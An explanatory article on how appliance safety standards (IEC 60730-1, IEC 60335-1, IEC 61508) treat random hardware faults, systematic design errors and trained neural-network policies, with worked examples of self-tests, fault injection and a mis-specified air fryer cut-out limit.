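# Random Hardware Faults, Systematic Faults and Trained Policies in Appliance Software Standards

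## What are random faults, systematic faults and appliance software classes?

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. An electric kettle switches off because a strip of two metals bends in the heat and opens a contact. Many appliances now leave such jobs to a program running on a microcontroller, a small computer on one chip. *What Product Development Teams Need to Know* (2026), from the testing company Intertek, explains why this change called for new rules. Laboratories used to qualify the older parts by running them through endurance tests and measuring how far their settings drifted, but such tests do not detect the ways a chip and its code can fail. Hardware can break at any moment in an appliance that left the factory in good order. The design can also contain a mistake, which is then present in every unit that leaves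 the factory.

The vocabulary for both cases comes largely from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its fourth part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. It defines a safety function as one meant to bring equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. For an oven, the function might be "cut the heater above 300 °C", and the safe state is "heater off". IEC notes that for some equipment, a safe state may last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. A robot arm holding a pan of hot oil is an example, since cutting its power may make it drop the pan.

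### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable computers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, although the words are interchangeable in everyday speech. The usual reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

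Suppose that one memory cell in a washing machine sticks at 0. This is a fault. The cell is part of the byte in which the program stores the drum speed. A speed of 64 revolutions a minute should be stored as the binary number 01000000, but the stuck cell turns the 1 into a 0, so the program reads a speed of 0. This wrong value in memory is an error. If the program then unlocks the door while the drum is moving, the machine has failed. Often a fault does not lead to a failure. It is dormant while the true speed has a 0 in that position, and the program may overwrite a wrong value before using it. A diagnostic is a check during operation that compares the state or output of the hardware with a reference. It has to catch the fault or the error before the machine fails.

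Avižienis and colleagues add that a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the function. In the second case, a machine can fail even though it meets its specification.

Some sources put the failure before the fault. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, follows the IEC's general vocabulary, in which a fault is the state an item enters after it has failed. In the slides' example, a shutdown valve must close within 15 seconds. If it takes longer, it fails and is then in a fault state. If it misses its target time but still closes within the 15 seconds, it has an error but no failure. IEC 61508 is closer to the computing usage. The OPC Foundation, an industrial-automation body, reproduces its definition of a fault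 as an abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's ability to perform its function. Putting the fault first suits software, where a defect can exist for years before anything goes wrong.

### Why one kind has a rate and the other recurs

IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from a degradation mechanism in the hardware. The underlying fault, such as a worn contact, a broken bond wire or a memory cell that no longer holds its charge, is called a random hardware fault. Each chip ages under its own history of heat and voltage, so a fault in one is little help in predicting when another will fail. Across a large number of chips, though, failures occur at a stable average rate, called the failure rate and written λ.

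For a constant λ, the chance that a given chip fails within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when the product is small. At an illustrative rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, an appliance that runs 1,000 hours a year has about one chance in 10,000 of such a failure each year. About a hundred in a million such appliances will have one each year, but nobody can predict which. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the rate is constant only in the middle of a component's life and differs during burn-in and wear-out. IEC 61508 also sets targets for safety systems in failures per hour, and the most ambitious target it allows for a single system in continuous use is 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour.

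IEC 61508-4 defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by modifying the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or some other relevant factor. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, repeats this definition. A systematic fault is the defect that causes such a failure.

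Suppose a slow cooker's timer program has a systematic fault. It keeps the elapsed seconds in a 16-bit counter, which returns to zero after 65,536 seconds, a little over 18 hours. The cooker is supposed to switch off after 20 hours, but the counter never gets that far, so the cooker stays on. Every cooker of that model behaves the same way each time someone leaves it on that long, and fitting a new circuit board with the same program changes nothing. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, an engineer's blog post, quotes notes from the oil and gas standard ISO 12489 saying that repair without modification will usually leave the cause of such a failure in place, and that anyone can reproduce the failure by applying the same conditions again.

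A rate per hour fits the cooker badly because the number of failures in a year depends on how many people leave it on for longer than 20 hours, which could change with one popular recipe. In the 2010 text, IEC states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A manufacturer may still claim to have met the numerical target for a safety function if it has met all of the standard's requirements, including those for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. The number then rests on experience and judgement about good practice, not on a count of failures. Lundteigen and Rausand mention, however, that if the triggering condition itself arrives at random, one can argue that the systematic failure is random too.

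The boundary is also unclear on the hardware side. The engineer at Analog Devices argues that many "random" chip failures would not have happened with a wider track or a thicker connection at the point that broke, which makes them look like design errors. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, objected to the word "degradation" because a few stray photons can randomly flip a bit in memory without degrading anything. Below, a flipped bit counts as a random hardware fault because it is physical and its timing is unpredictable. The Analog Devices engineer concludes that the argument may be a bit academic, because IEC 61508 has measures for both kinds of fault. Engineers can handle random faults with diagnostics and duplicate hardware, but they guard against systematic faults mainly through discipline in specifying, writing and testing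 the product.

### The appliance standards and their classes

Two IEC standards apply these ideas to household equipment. IEC 60730-1 covers automatic electrical controls, such as thermostats and timers. In the current sixth edition, IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2022), the rules for electronics and their software are in Annex H. IEC 60335-1 covers the whole appliance. In edition 4.2, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), the software rules are in Annex R, and the committee adapted them from IEC 60730-1. Both annexes grade software or control functions by what depends on them, and the grade determines how much evidence an assessor will want about hardware fault detection and how the developers worked.

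The grades are Class A, B and C. In Intertek's description of the current classes, a Class A function is one that nobody relies on for safety, such as a clock display, and it needs no functional safety evaluation. Class B functions prevent fire, electric shock or injury, and they must tolerate a single fault. Class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosion, and a gas burner control would be a typical example. They must also tolerate a second fault. Designers usually meet this requirement with two channels, each a complete path from input to output that can carry out the safety function alone. The other option is a single channel with independent monitoring. The idea of a first and a second fault goes back at least to the 2010 edition of the controls standard, which lists it among the changes (IEC, 2010).

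An older wording, still in circulation, differs on a point that matters for learned behaviour. Microchip's *Software Classes* defines Class B software as software intended to keep a fault in the appliance, "other than a software fault", from becoming dangerous. Class C software is intended to prevent hazards without the help of other protective devices. The application note cites clauses H.2.21.1 to H.2.21.3 but no edition. The wording probably comes from the 1999 edition of IEC 60730-1 with its 2003 amendment, because the 2006 appliance standard uses the term "software class B" in the same way and refers to that edition.

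In the older Class B, the initial fault is outside the software, such as a relay that welds shut or a sensor that breaks, and the software is the second line of defence. The responsible committee turned this into a test in an interpretation sheet that it attached to the appliance standard in February 2007. IEC prints the sheet at the front of edition 4.2. Software is Class B if its failure causes a hazard only in the presence of another fault in the appliance, and Class C if its failure alone would cause the hazard.

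The present wording, at least in Intertek's paraphrase, has no such exclusion and classifies software by the type of harm instead. The two approaches can put the same function in different classes. For example, a washing machine's door lock might be controlled by one program, with no mechanical interlock as a backup. That function is Class B today because the harm is an injury from a spinning drum. Under the 2007 test it would be Class C, because a software failure alone could open the door. The meaning of "Class B software" therefore depends on which edition the assessor applied.

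### A trained policy, and three causes of one motion

In the software described so far, a programmer writes each rule. A trained policy is instead a function, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to actions and gets its parameters from training. ISO/IEC describes machine learning as inducing a function's behaviour from observation and extracting the key parameters that determine that behaviour.

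In symbols, the policy computes *a* = π_θ(*s*), where *s* is the list of sensor readings, *a* is the action and θ stands for the parameters. A very small network would work in two steps:

*h* = max(0, *Ws* + *b*), then *a* = *Vh* + *c*

The parameters θ are the numbers in the tables *W* and *V* and the lists *b* and *c*. Training adjusts them over many trials until the actions score well on a measure the developers chose. The developers then usually freeze θ and copy it into the appliance's memory. The program that runs the policy is short, with a few loops that multiply and add. The same loops would steer a vacuum cleaner if the memory held other numbers. A reader can find the line in an oven's source code that cuts the heater, but will generally find no entry in θ that means "slow down near people", because that behaviour, if the policy has it, comes from many numbers acting together.

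Under IEC 61508, these numbers still count as software. IEC defines software to include data as well as programs and rules, and notes that software is independent of the medium that holds it. It seems to follow that a damaged memory cell corrupts one copy of the policy but doesn't change the policy the manufacturer released.

Suppose a kitchen robot arm must not move faster than 0.25 m/s while a person is near, but it swings a pan past the cook's hand at 1 m/s. (The limit and other details are illustrative.) That motion could have at least three different causes.

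In one case, the arm runs a hand-written program that reads its speed limit from memory, and a bit in that memory has flipped. In the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, 0.25 and 1.0 differ in only one bit, so a single flip can make the limit four times too high. The fault is the flipped bit, the error is the value 1.0 where 0.25 belongs, and the failure is the fast swing. An identical arm next door still keeps to its limit, and writing the correct value back into memory fixes the fault. A bit could also flip in a parameter of a trained policy, and that would be a random hardware fault too.

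In another case, the memory works correctly but the speed limit is wrong. An engineer copied the limit for an empty kitchen into the specification for an occupied one, the programmer implemented 1.0 m/s as specified, and the tester checked the arm against the same specification. Every arm of this model will therefore pass people at that speed whenever a task calls for it. This is a systematic fault, and removing it requires correcting the specification and the program.

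In the remaining history, a trained policy sets the speed directly, with no separate limit after it. During training, the developers penalised every motion above 0.25 m/s near a person, and the policy learned to slow down in nearly all the situations it met. The cook then reaches in from behind a cupboard door, at an angle that hardly ever occurred in training, and the policy outputs 1 m/s for those sensor readings. The parameters θ are exactly as the manufacturer released them, the processor made no arithmetic errors, and the specification correctly gives the limit as 0.25 m/s. Another arm with the same parameters and sensor readings would make the same swing. A correctly computed dangerous output is an action like this one, which creates a hazard although the hardware executed the stored policy without error.

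## Which hardware faults must appliance software detect, and how?

Both appliance standards contain a table of faults that the software of a Class B or Class C function must detect. The table is organized by microcontroller part, and each row names a fault and the checks an assessor will accept. Texas Instruments (2023), a chip maker, lists the faults for the two classes side by side. VDE (2025), a German testing institute, lists the accepted Class B checks in a report on self-test routines that another chip maker, NXP, supplies to appliance manufacturers. The table below combines these two sources.

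A register is a small store inside the processor for the numbers it is working on, and the program counter is the register that holds the address of the next instruction. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor leave its current task for an urgent one, such as reading a sensor. Fixed memory holds the program and its constants, while variable memory holds values that change. A stuck-at fault leaves a bit at 0 or 1 whatever the program writes to it. DC faults also include short circuits between signal lines. A parity bit is an extra bit stored with each word of memory to make the total number of 1s even, so a single flipped bit can be detected because it makes the total odd.

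| Component | Class B fault | Class C fault | Checks accepted for Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | Stuck-at | DC fault | Functional test; periodic self-test with a memory test or parity bit |
| Instruction decoding and execution | None named | Wrong decoding or execution | – |
| Program counter | Stuck-at | DC fault | Functional test; periodic self-test; time-slot monitoring; monitoring of the program sequence |
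| Processor addressing and data paths | None named | DC fault | – |
| Interrupts | None, or too frequent | The same, for different sources | Functional test; time-slot monitoring |
| Clock | Wrong frequency | Wrong frequency | Frequency monitoring; time-slot monitoring |
| Fixed memory | All single-bit faults | All single- and double-bit errors | One or several checksums; parity bit |
| Variable memory | DC fault | DC fault and dynamic cross links | Periodic static memory test; parity bit |
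| Memory addressing | Stuck-at | DC fault | Parity bit that also covers the address |
| Internal data path | Stuck-at; wrong address | DC fault; wrong or multiple address | Parity bit, covering the address where relevant |
| External communication: data | Single- and double-bit errors | Up to triple-bit errors | Multi-bit redundancy; cyclic redundancy check; repeated transfer; protocol test |
| External communication: timing | Wrong time or sequence | Wrong time or sequence | Time-slot monitoring; scheduled transmission, among others |
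| Inputs and outputs | Open and short circuits, or as the product standard specifies | The same | Plausibility check |
| Monitoring devices and comparators | None named | Any output outside the specification | – |
| Custom chips | Any output outside the specification | The same | Periodic self-test |

Some parts have no Class B entry. For example, only the Class C column directly covers a processor that adds two numbers wrongly because its instruction decoder is broken. In other rows, Class C covers more faults than Class B. In variable memory, for instance, it includes dynamic cross links, in which writing to one cell changes another.

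The sources sometimes describe the same row differently. For fixed memory in Class C, the chip maker Renesas gives "99.6% coverage of all information errors" where Texas Instruments gives single- and double-bit errors. The percentage is very close to 1 − 1/256, the share of random corruptions that an 8-bit check value catches, since a corrupted memory has one chance in 256 of producing the right value. For communication data in Class B, VDE's report gives "Hamming distance 3" instead of single- and double-bit errors, and here the two descriptions agree. The Hamming distance between two messages is the number of bits in which they differ. If all valid messages differ in at least three bits, one or two flips cannot turn one valid message into another.

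VDE tested the routines against the 2013 edition of the controls standard with amendments up to 2020, and against the 2010 edition of the appliance standard with amendments up to 2016. IEC has since replaced both. IEC's list of significant changes in the 2020 appliance standard includes only one change to the fault tables, revised requirements for external communication, so the other rows have probably changed little. Clause numbers in the controls standard have changed. VDE's report puts the assessment of faults in electronic circuits under H.27, but IEC's 2020 draft of the sixth edition puts it under H.13.

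### Four checks, step by step

The quality of a diagnostic depends largely on how independent its reference is.

To test an 8-bit register, a routine can copy its contents elsewhere, write the pattern 01010101, read the register back and compare the result with the pattern, which is a constant in the program. The routine then repeats the procedure with 10101010, so that every bit has to hold both a 0 and a 1, and restores the old contents. If the same bit is stuck at 0 in this register as in the washing machine's memory, the pattern 01010101 comes back as 00010101, so the test finds the fault even while it is dormant. Neighbouring bits hold opposite values in both patterns, which helps to reveal a short circuit between them. However, the same processor carries out the comparison, so a fault in the part that compares can hide the fault in the register.

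Appliances use a checksum to detect faults in fixed memory. When the manufacturer builds the software, a tool computes a check value from all the bytes and stores it with the program. During operation, the appliance recomputes the value from the bytes in memory and compares it with the stored one to detect changes from the software as released.

The simplest check value is the last 8 bits of the sum of the bytes. Three bytes with the values 20, 35 and 200 give 255. If a bit flip turns the 20 into 21, the sum is 256, which leaves 0 in 8 bits, and the comparison fails. Any single flip changes the check value, but two flips can cancel. For example, the bytes 21, 34 and 200 also give 255. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the memory as one long binary number and keeps the remainder of a special kind of division. With a suitable divisor, it catches every double-bit error up to a certain memory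 size. Some chips have a dedicated circuit for CRCs, and in a companion report, VDE (2025) passed an NXP routine that uses one.

To detect a clock fault, the appliance needs a second clock for comparison. Suppose the processor runs at 48 MHz and the board also has a watch crystal that ticks 32,768 times a second. The routine starts a counter on the main clock, waits for 32 ticks of the crystal and reads the counter, which should show 46,875. With a tolerance of 5%, it accepts anything from about 44,500 to 49,200. A processor at half speed would count only about 23,400. Without this check, a 30-minute heating limit on that processor would last an hour, even though the processor executed every instruction correctly. The check misses a fault that slows both clocks in the same proportion, so it detects very little if both derive from one oscillator.

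A watchdog timer is a counter that resets the chip unless the program restarts the counter in time. It is a common form of the time-slot monitoring in the table. If a control loop takes 10 milliseconds, the designer might let the program restart the watchdog only between 8 and 12 milliseconds after the last restart. When the program counter sticks, the program stops reaching the restart instruction, so the time runs out and the chip resets with the heater off. The watchdog uses its own clock to compare the time since the last restart with the designer's limits. VDE's form for the controls standard requires time-slot monitoring to respond to both an upper and a lower limit. An upper limit alone would not catch a runaway program that restarts the watchdog too often.

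A watchdog checks that the program reaches one point on schedule, but not what the program does in between. Monitoring the program sequence fills part of this gap. Each stage of the loop can add a number to a running value, which the program compares at the end with the value that the correct order would give. The watchdog itself can also be defective, so NXP's library tests after power-on that the watchdog resets the chip at the right time. The library also places a known pattern at both ends of the stack, the area of memory where the program keeps temporary values. If the pattern has changed, the stack has overrun its boundary.

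Such a library meets only part of the fault table's requirements. Microchip's *Class B Requirements* explains that plausibility checks on inputs and outputs depend on the application, so Microchip's library cannot cover the whole table. Renesas lists Class C routines only for the processor, clock, memory and internal data paths, leaving the manufacturer to cover the communication, input and output rows.

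### Tolerating one fault, or two

Class C is harder to design for because the design must survive a second fault. The definition that Texas Instruments quotes also puts a function in Class C if its failure "could directly cause a hazard in the appliance". Under that wording, the washing machine's door lock with no mechanical backup would be Class C even today.

VDE's forms list three structures for each class. A Class B function may use a single channel with a functional test, in which the unit is given test data before it operates. Microchip's *Control Structures* takes this to mean a test done only at manufacture, which is acceptable only if no component needs periodic testing. Another Class B structure is a single channel with periodic self-test, which repeats checks like the four above while the appliance runs. Microchip describes it as the safer of the two and says single-channel structures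 are the usual choice because they are cheap. The remaining Class B structure is two channels without comparison, which Microchip describes as two microcontrollers that do different jobs and can each check that the other is working. One of them can be a cheap chip that only supervises.

For Class C, the options are a single channel with periodic self-test and monitoring, two identical channels with comparison, or two diverse channels with comparison. In the two-channel designs, both channels compute the result and the appliance goes to its safe state if they disagree, so the correct result doesn't have to be specified in advance. Diverse channels differ in hardware or program, which makes it less likely that one cause will affect both in the same way. The standard also permits other structures if they provide equivalent safety.

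The comparison matters because a backup can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a gas burner has two channels, each able to close the gas valve. If a relay in one of them welds shut, the other still closes the valve and the burner seems to work normally, but the next fault could leave the gas on. At the illustrative rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the chance that the remaining channel fails during the following 10,000 hours of operation is about one in 1,000. If the appliance detects the welded relay within an hour, the chance of a second failure in that time is about one in ten million.

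VDE's forms contain several Class C rules that serve this purpose:

- The loss of one of the two channels counts as an error in itself.
- A two-channel design needs further checks for faults that the comparison cannot find.
- If a single fault can disable the primary safeguard, there must be a secondary safeguard.
- Once the appliance has detected a fault, an independent means must be able to carry out the response, so that the faulty part does not have to switch itself off.

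In Class B as well, a design that keeps two copies of its data in the same memory component must store them in different formats. Otherwise the same defect might damage both copies in the same way.

Every check also has a deadline. Under the controls standard, the manufacturer declares a detection time and a response, and the assessor judges during the fault analysis whether the time is acceptable. Under the appliance standard, detection must come before the fault can make the appliance violate the clause on abnormal operation. Microchip gives the practical rule that the interval between tests must typically be shorter than the time a fault takes to cause a hazard. In the worst case the fault appears just after a test has passed its location, so the designer needs

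test interval + reaction time < time from fault to hazard.

A memory test once a minute is enough for an oven that takes five minutes to overheat, but too slow for a robot arm that moves at 1 m/s and can reach a cook's hand 30 cm away in 0.3 seconds. The deadline for detecting a fault depends on the whole appliance, so VDE leaves it to the user of NXP's routines to show that the appliance meets the limit in the appliance standard.

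### When the program runs a neural network

The fault tables have no row for neural networks, but the hardware stores and processes a network's parameters, or weights, like any other data. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) reached a similar view in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, which examines how machine learning fits the functional safety standard for cars. They classed a neuron randomly changing its connection during operation as a conventional fault in the software that runs the network, rather than a fault peculiar to neural networks.

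They list fault injection among the techniques in the car standard that work on networks without modification. The tester breaks links or changes weights at random and observes the output. This can be done by hand for a very small policy. Let the kitchen arm's speed be max(0, *w* × *d*), where *d* is the distance to the nearest person in metres and the weight *w* is 0.5. At 0.4 m, the policy commands 0.2 m/s, below the limit of 0.25 m/s. The common 32-bit number format has a sign bit, 8 exponent bits that set the size of the number and 23 fraction bits that set its finer value. Flipping one bit of *w* at a time gives these results.

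| Bit flipped | Weight becomes | Speed command at 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 | 0.2 m/s |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 | 0.3 m/s |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 0.4 m/s |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | Far beyond the motor's top speed |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 0 |

Flipping the highest fraction bit, the lowest exponent bit or the highest exponent bit takes the arm over its limit. The other 29 single-bit flips leave it at or below 0.25 m/s, and several nearly stop it. At a distance of 0.1 m, only flipping the highest exponent bit is dangerous. The same damaged weight can therefore be harmless for one sensor reading and hazardous for another, which is a reason to inject faults across many readings.

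Developers often store a policy's weights as 8-bit whole numbers so that it fits on a small chip. If one step stands for 0.01, the weight 0.5 becomes 50. A bit flip can change the weight by at most 128 steps, so a value like 10³⁸ cannot occur. The worst flip turns 50 into 114, and the arm moves at about 0.46 m/s. This error is less extreme but harder to notice, because that is a normal speed in an empty kitchen.

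A neuron with one input exaggerates some of these effects. In a policy where each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, changing one weight from 0.5 to 0.75 may barely affect the sum, while changing it to 10³⁸ outweighs every other term. The highest exponent bits probably matter most in large policies too, but the size of the effect depends on the network, so developers would have to measure it by injecting faults into their own policy.

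A checksum avoids this question because it detects bit flips whether or not the bit is critical. If the weights stay in fixed memory, the periodic checksum covers them like any other constants. A CRC is also better than a plain sum here. If an addressing fault makes the processor read two blocks of weights in the wrong order, the network computes something quite different, but the sum of the bytes is unchanged.

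Many designs copy the weights to variable memory at start-up because it is faster to read, but the Class B row for variable memory gives less protection. It lists DC faults, and one accepted check is a static memory test, which writes patterns and reads them back in the same way as the register test. This test finds cells that cannot hold a value, but misses a working cell whose contents were flipped by a stray particle (a soft error). The test would save the wrong weight, find that the cell works and restore the wrong weight. The other accepted check, a parity bit, catches a single flip whenever the processor reads the word. Because the weights never change during operation, the designer can also run a checksum over the copy.

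A draft of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), which covers the control systems of industrial machines, adds a section on how to avoid and control soft errors and how to include their rate in the estimated frequency of dangerous failures. The section is guidance and does not apply to appliances, but it is relevant to those that run trained policies, because a policy with many megabytes of weights has far more bits that can flip than a thermostat program does.

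A larger policy also makes the deadline harder to meet. At an illustrative checking speed of 10 megabytes per second, a full checksum of a policy with one million 8-bit weights takes 0.1 seconds, which is within the arm's 0.3-second deadline. With 100 million weights, it takes 10 seconds. The arm could act on a damaged weight many times before the test reached it, so a designer would need parity on every read or a faster checking circuit.

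A watchdog suits a simple network well. The network performs the same number of multiplications whatever the sensors report, so its running time hardly varies and the designer can set a narrow window. Input checks are still important because if a broken wire makes the distance sensor report 2 m all the time, the policy will command a high speed even though its weights are intact. The plausibility check on the input has to detect this fault.

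An accelerator, a circuit that does thousands of multiplications at once, is harder to place in the tables. A separate accelerator chip would seem to belong with custom chips, for which even Class B covers any output outside the functional specification and the accepted check is a periodic self-test. Many microcontrollers, however, have an accelerator on the same piece of silicon as the processor. It is more cautious to treat these accelerators as custom chips too. If an assessor treated one as part of the processor, its multiplication errors could fall outside the table, because Class B names no processor fault for wrong execution.

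For the self-test, the appliance can run stored sensor readings through the accelerator and compare the output with one the manufacturer recorded from a healthy unit. This test can miss faults, just as a register test with only one pattern can. A multiplier that receives a zero will return zero even if most of its bits are stuck at 0, so the manufacturer has to choose inputs, and probably special test weights, that give every multiplier varied numbers.

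## How do appliance standards deal with design errors?

A self-test compares the hardware with a reference, so it finds units that have departed from their design. It does not find a mistake in the design itself, because the reference contains the same mistake. Engineers can avoid or control such systematic faults. Avoidance means preventing them or finding them before release, through work such as reviews and tests. Control means building the product to stay safe even if a systematic fault remains during operation.

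Suppose one branch of an oven's program skips the temperature check. A code reviewer who spots this avoids a systematic fault. If nobody spots it, a monitor can still control the fault by detecting the missing step and switching off the heater.

The general standard, IEC 61508, uses both approaches. Its second part (IEC, 1999) covers the control of failures during operation in one annex and the avoidance of systematic failures during development in another. The annex on control has sections on both hardware and systematic failures. The appliance standards also separate control from avoidance. The current controls standard defines the terms for error avoidance separately from those for fault control. In the appliance standard, one half of the software annex contains the fault tables and permitted structures, and the other half contains measures that developers must take "to avoid systematic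 faults in the software".

IEC deleted the terms "software Class B" and "software Class C" from the 2020 edition of the appliance standard, which instead has one table of "general" fault conditions and one of "specific" fault conditions. The tables correspond closely to the Class B and Class C columns, so the older names are still convenient shorthand.

### From the specification to the code

The development rules come from IEC 61508 too. The fourth edition of the controls standard, IEC's *Automatic electrical controls for household and similar use* (2010), lists software techniques from IEC 61508-3, the software part of that standard, among its main changes. It also contains a V-model, a V-shaped diagram of the software's life cycle. In a V-model, developers work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of single modules to a test of the complete software.

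In the appliance standard, the chain looks like this.

| Step | What the manufacturer documents | Reference for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Each safety function and its response time; the software faults to control; interfaces; the compiler and its settings | No earlier document |
| Architecture | The modules and the safety functions they serve; interrupts; data flow; timing | Safety requirements |
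| Module design | The function, interfaces and data of each module | Architecture |
| Code | Structured source code | Module design |
| Validation | Test cases, test data and results | Safety requirements |
| Changes | The hazards that the change may affect, the change and the reasons for it; an analysis of its impact | Planned checks for the change |

The checks on architecture, module design and code use static analysis, which examines the documents and the code without running the program. For example, a reviewer can trace every route through the code, follow a sensor reading from the input to the heater, or walk through the design with colleagues. Validation runs the software on simulated inputs, which must include the signals of normal operation, occurrences that the developers anticipate, and undesired conditions that require the system to act.

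Most of the specific techniques are only examples. The annex suggests writing the specification with state diagrams and following coding standards that limit interrupts and pointers. A manufacturer can choose other techniques but cannot skip a step of the chain. Intertek, which carries out such evaluations, expects dated, versioned documents that other developers and certification engineers can understand.

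IEC 61508-3 grades its measures by the level of confidence that the software must justify, so the measures are stricter for more critical software (IEC, 2010). The appliance standard instead applies the same development rules to both of its fault tables. Class C has stricter requirements for fault detection and structure, but no extra rules on how developers work.

### A cut-out at 260 °C instead of 206 °C

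A hypothetical air fryer cooks at up to 190 °C. A thermostat controls the temperature, and a separate software cut-out switches off the heater if the thermostat sticks. A plastic bracket near the heater softens at 220 °C, so an engineer chooses 206 °C for the cut-out. Someone miscopies the figure into the safety requirements as 260 °C, and both the programmer and the tester work from that document.

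The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Technical Requirements for Safety-Related Systems* (2011) classes specification errors as systematic faults and notes that they may cause a failure only under a particular combination of inputs. In this case, no failure occurs as long as the thermostat works.

One evening the thermostat sticks. At 230 °C the program compares 230 with 260 and leaves the heater on. Meanwhile, every hardware diagnostic passes:

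- The registers hold both test patterns.
- The clock check counts the right number of ticks.
- The program restarts the watchdog on time and completes its steps in the right order.
- The plausibility check accepts the reading, because a working sensor can report 230 °C.
- The checksum matches, because the build tool calculated it from a program that already contained 260.

Whether the checksum detects a wrong limit depends on when the error occurred. In binary, 206 and 260 differ in five bits. If those five bits had flipped in one fryer after release, the checksum would have detected the change. So would a single parity bit, because five is an odd number. The fryer with the swapped digits has the same wrong limit in memory, but its reference is wrong as well, so the check passes.

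Buying certified self-test routines does not protect against design errors in the manufacturer's own application. A fryer with the wrong temperature limit can still use routines that VDE has certified, because the limit is part of the application and the certification covers only the routines.

The development checks would probably have found the mistake if the programmer had made it. The module design would have 206 °C and the code 260 °C, and a test at 207 °C would show the heater still on. When the mistake is in the requirements, every later document repeats it. The techniques suggested in the annex include boundary value analysis, in which the tester tries values on either side of a limit. The tester would see the heater stay on at 259 °C and switch off at 261 °C, and record a pass. Intertek also mentions tests of safety functions on the production line, and these would pass every fryer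 that cuts out at 260 °C.

A reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing the requirements with something outside the chain, such as the bracket's data sheet. A risk assessment would be the natural place to do this, but Intertek points out that the controls standard does not explicitly require one. The standard for the particular product may require one, and an assessment may also be necessary if that standard does not clearly define the safety functions. An engineer could also find the mistake while preparing the fault tree, which Microchip lists among the documents needed for certification. A fault tree starts from a hazard and works back to its possible causes. An engineer who starts from "the bracket softens" has to ask at what temperature that happens, and could then notice that 220 is lower than 260.

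Testing the whole fryer can also reveal the wrong limit, because the appliance standard's clauses on heating and abnormal operation set criteria that do not depend on the manufacturer's specification. However, the test conditions must be severe enough. A laboratory can disable the thermostat and let the fryer heat up. If the temperature climbs to 260 °C, the bracket softens before the cut-out acts, and the laboratory will probably see the damage. If the temperature levels off at 215 °C, the bracket survives and the fryer passes, although the cut-out should have acted at 206 °C. The same model might reach 240 °C in a kitchen where grease blocks the vent.

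### Design errors that the appliance can catch while it runs

The appliance standards deal with design errors through more than rules on development. The software annex requires measures to "control and avoid" software-related faults, and the safety requirements must include the software faults that the appliance has to control. Some of the checks in the fault tables can catch design errors as well as hardware faults, although the standard does not require all of these checks.

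| Run-time measure | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of the program sequence | One of four options for the program counter | One of several options, in combination with time-slot monitoring |
| Plausibility check on inputs and outputs | The only check listed | Other checks, such as comparing inputs or verifying outputs |
| Range checks inside the program | Recommended | Recommended |
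| Different formats for two copies of data in one memory component | Required | Required |
| Two diverse channels with comparison | Allowed | One of three permitted structures |

Program sequence monitoring can also detect a programmer's mistake that sends the program down the wrong path. Suppose the fryer has a rarely used "keep warm" mode in which a faulty branch skips the temperature comparison. The running value at the end of the loop is then wrong, and the monitor switches off the heater. A periodic self-test of the program counter would comply equally well but would not catch this mistake. The monitor would also miss the error if the designer forgot the temperature comparison altogether, because the expected sequence would omit it too.

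Plausibility checks can catch a conversion formula that turns a hot sensor's signal into −50 °C. In the fryer, such a check could compensate for the wrong limit by luck. If another engineer knew that the fryer never cooks above 190 °C and programmed it to treat readings above 215 °C as a broken sensor, the heater would switch off at 215 °C. The annex recommends similar range checks within the program, which it calls defensive programming, but only in a note.

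Comparing two identical channels cannot reveal a design error, because both contain it and their outputs match. Comparing diverse channels can. The slow cooker's 16-bit timer returned to zero after about 18 hours, before it could reach the 20-hour limit. If a second team had built the other channel with a 32-bit counter, the channels would have differed after 18 hours and the cooker would have switched off. In the fryer, however, two teams working from the same requirements will both program 260 °C. The second channel catches that error only if its designers get the limit from another source, such as the bracket's data sheet. A manufacturer of a Class C control can avoid this extra work by choosing one of the other two structures.

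The rule about different formats has even less effect on design errors, although IEC relates it to software diversity. A common method stores a number once normally and once with every bit inverted. The fryer would then hold two consistent copies of 260.

In an October 2025 amendment to the appliance standard, IEC added definitions for another kind of protection, partitioning, which splits software into modules with different functions and defined interfaces between them. Where safety modules share a chip with other software, partitioning helps prevent one module from accidentally overwriting another's memory. For example, a bug in the fryer's recipe display would be less likely to change the cut-out limit. The amendment lists separate microprocessors and dedicated memory on a shared microprocessor as ways to achieve this separation.

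These measures are a partial exception to the claim about process rules. The appliance can catch a design error at run time when the error violates a separately set expectation, such as an order of steps, a range of readings or the output of another channel. The tables do not require manufacturers to set a separate expectation for each safety limit.

### What the rules assume about the code

The development rules rely on comparing one description with another, so someone must first write down what each part of the program should do. This is easy for the fryer. The heater is required to switch off above a certain temperature, the module design specifies which module compares the reading with the limit, and one line of code makes the comparison. Because there is only one comparison, a reviewer who reads the code and a tester who tries two temperatures can together establish what happens at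 every other temperature.

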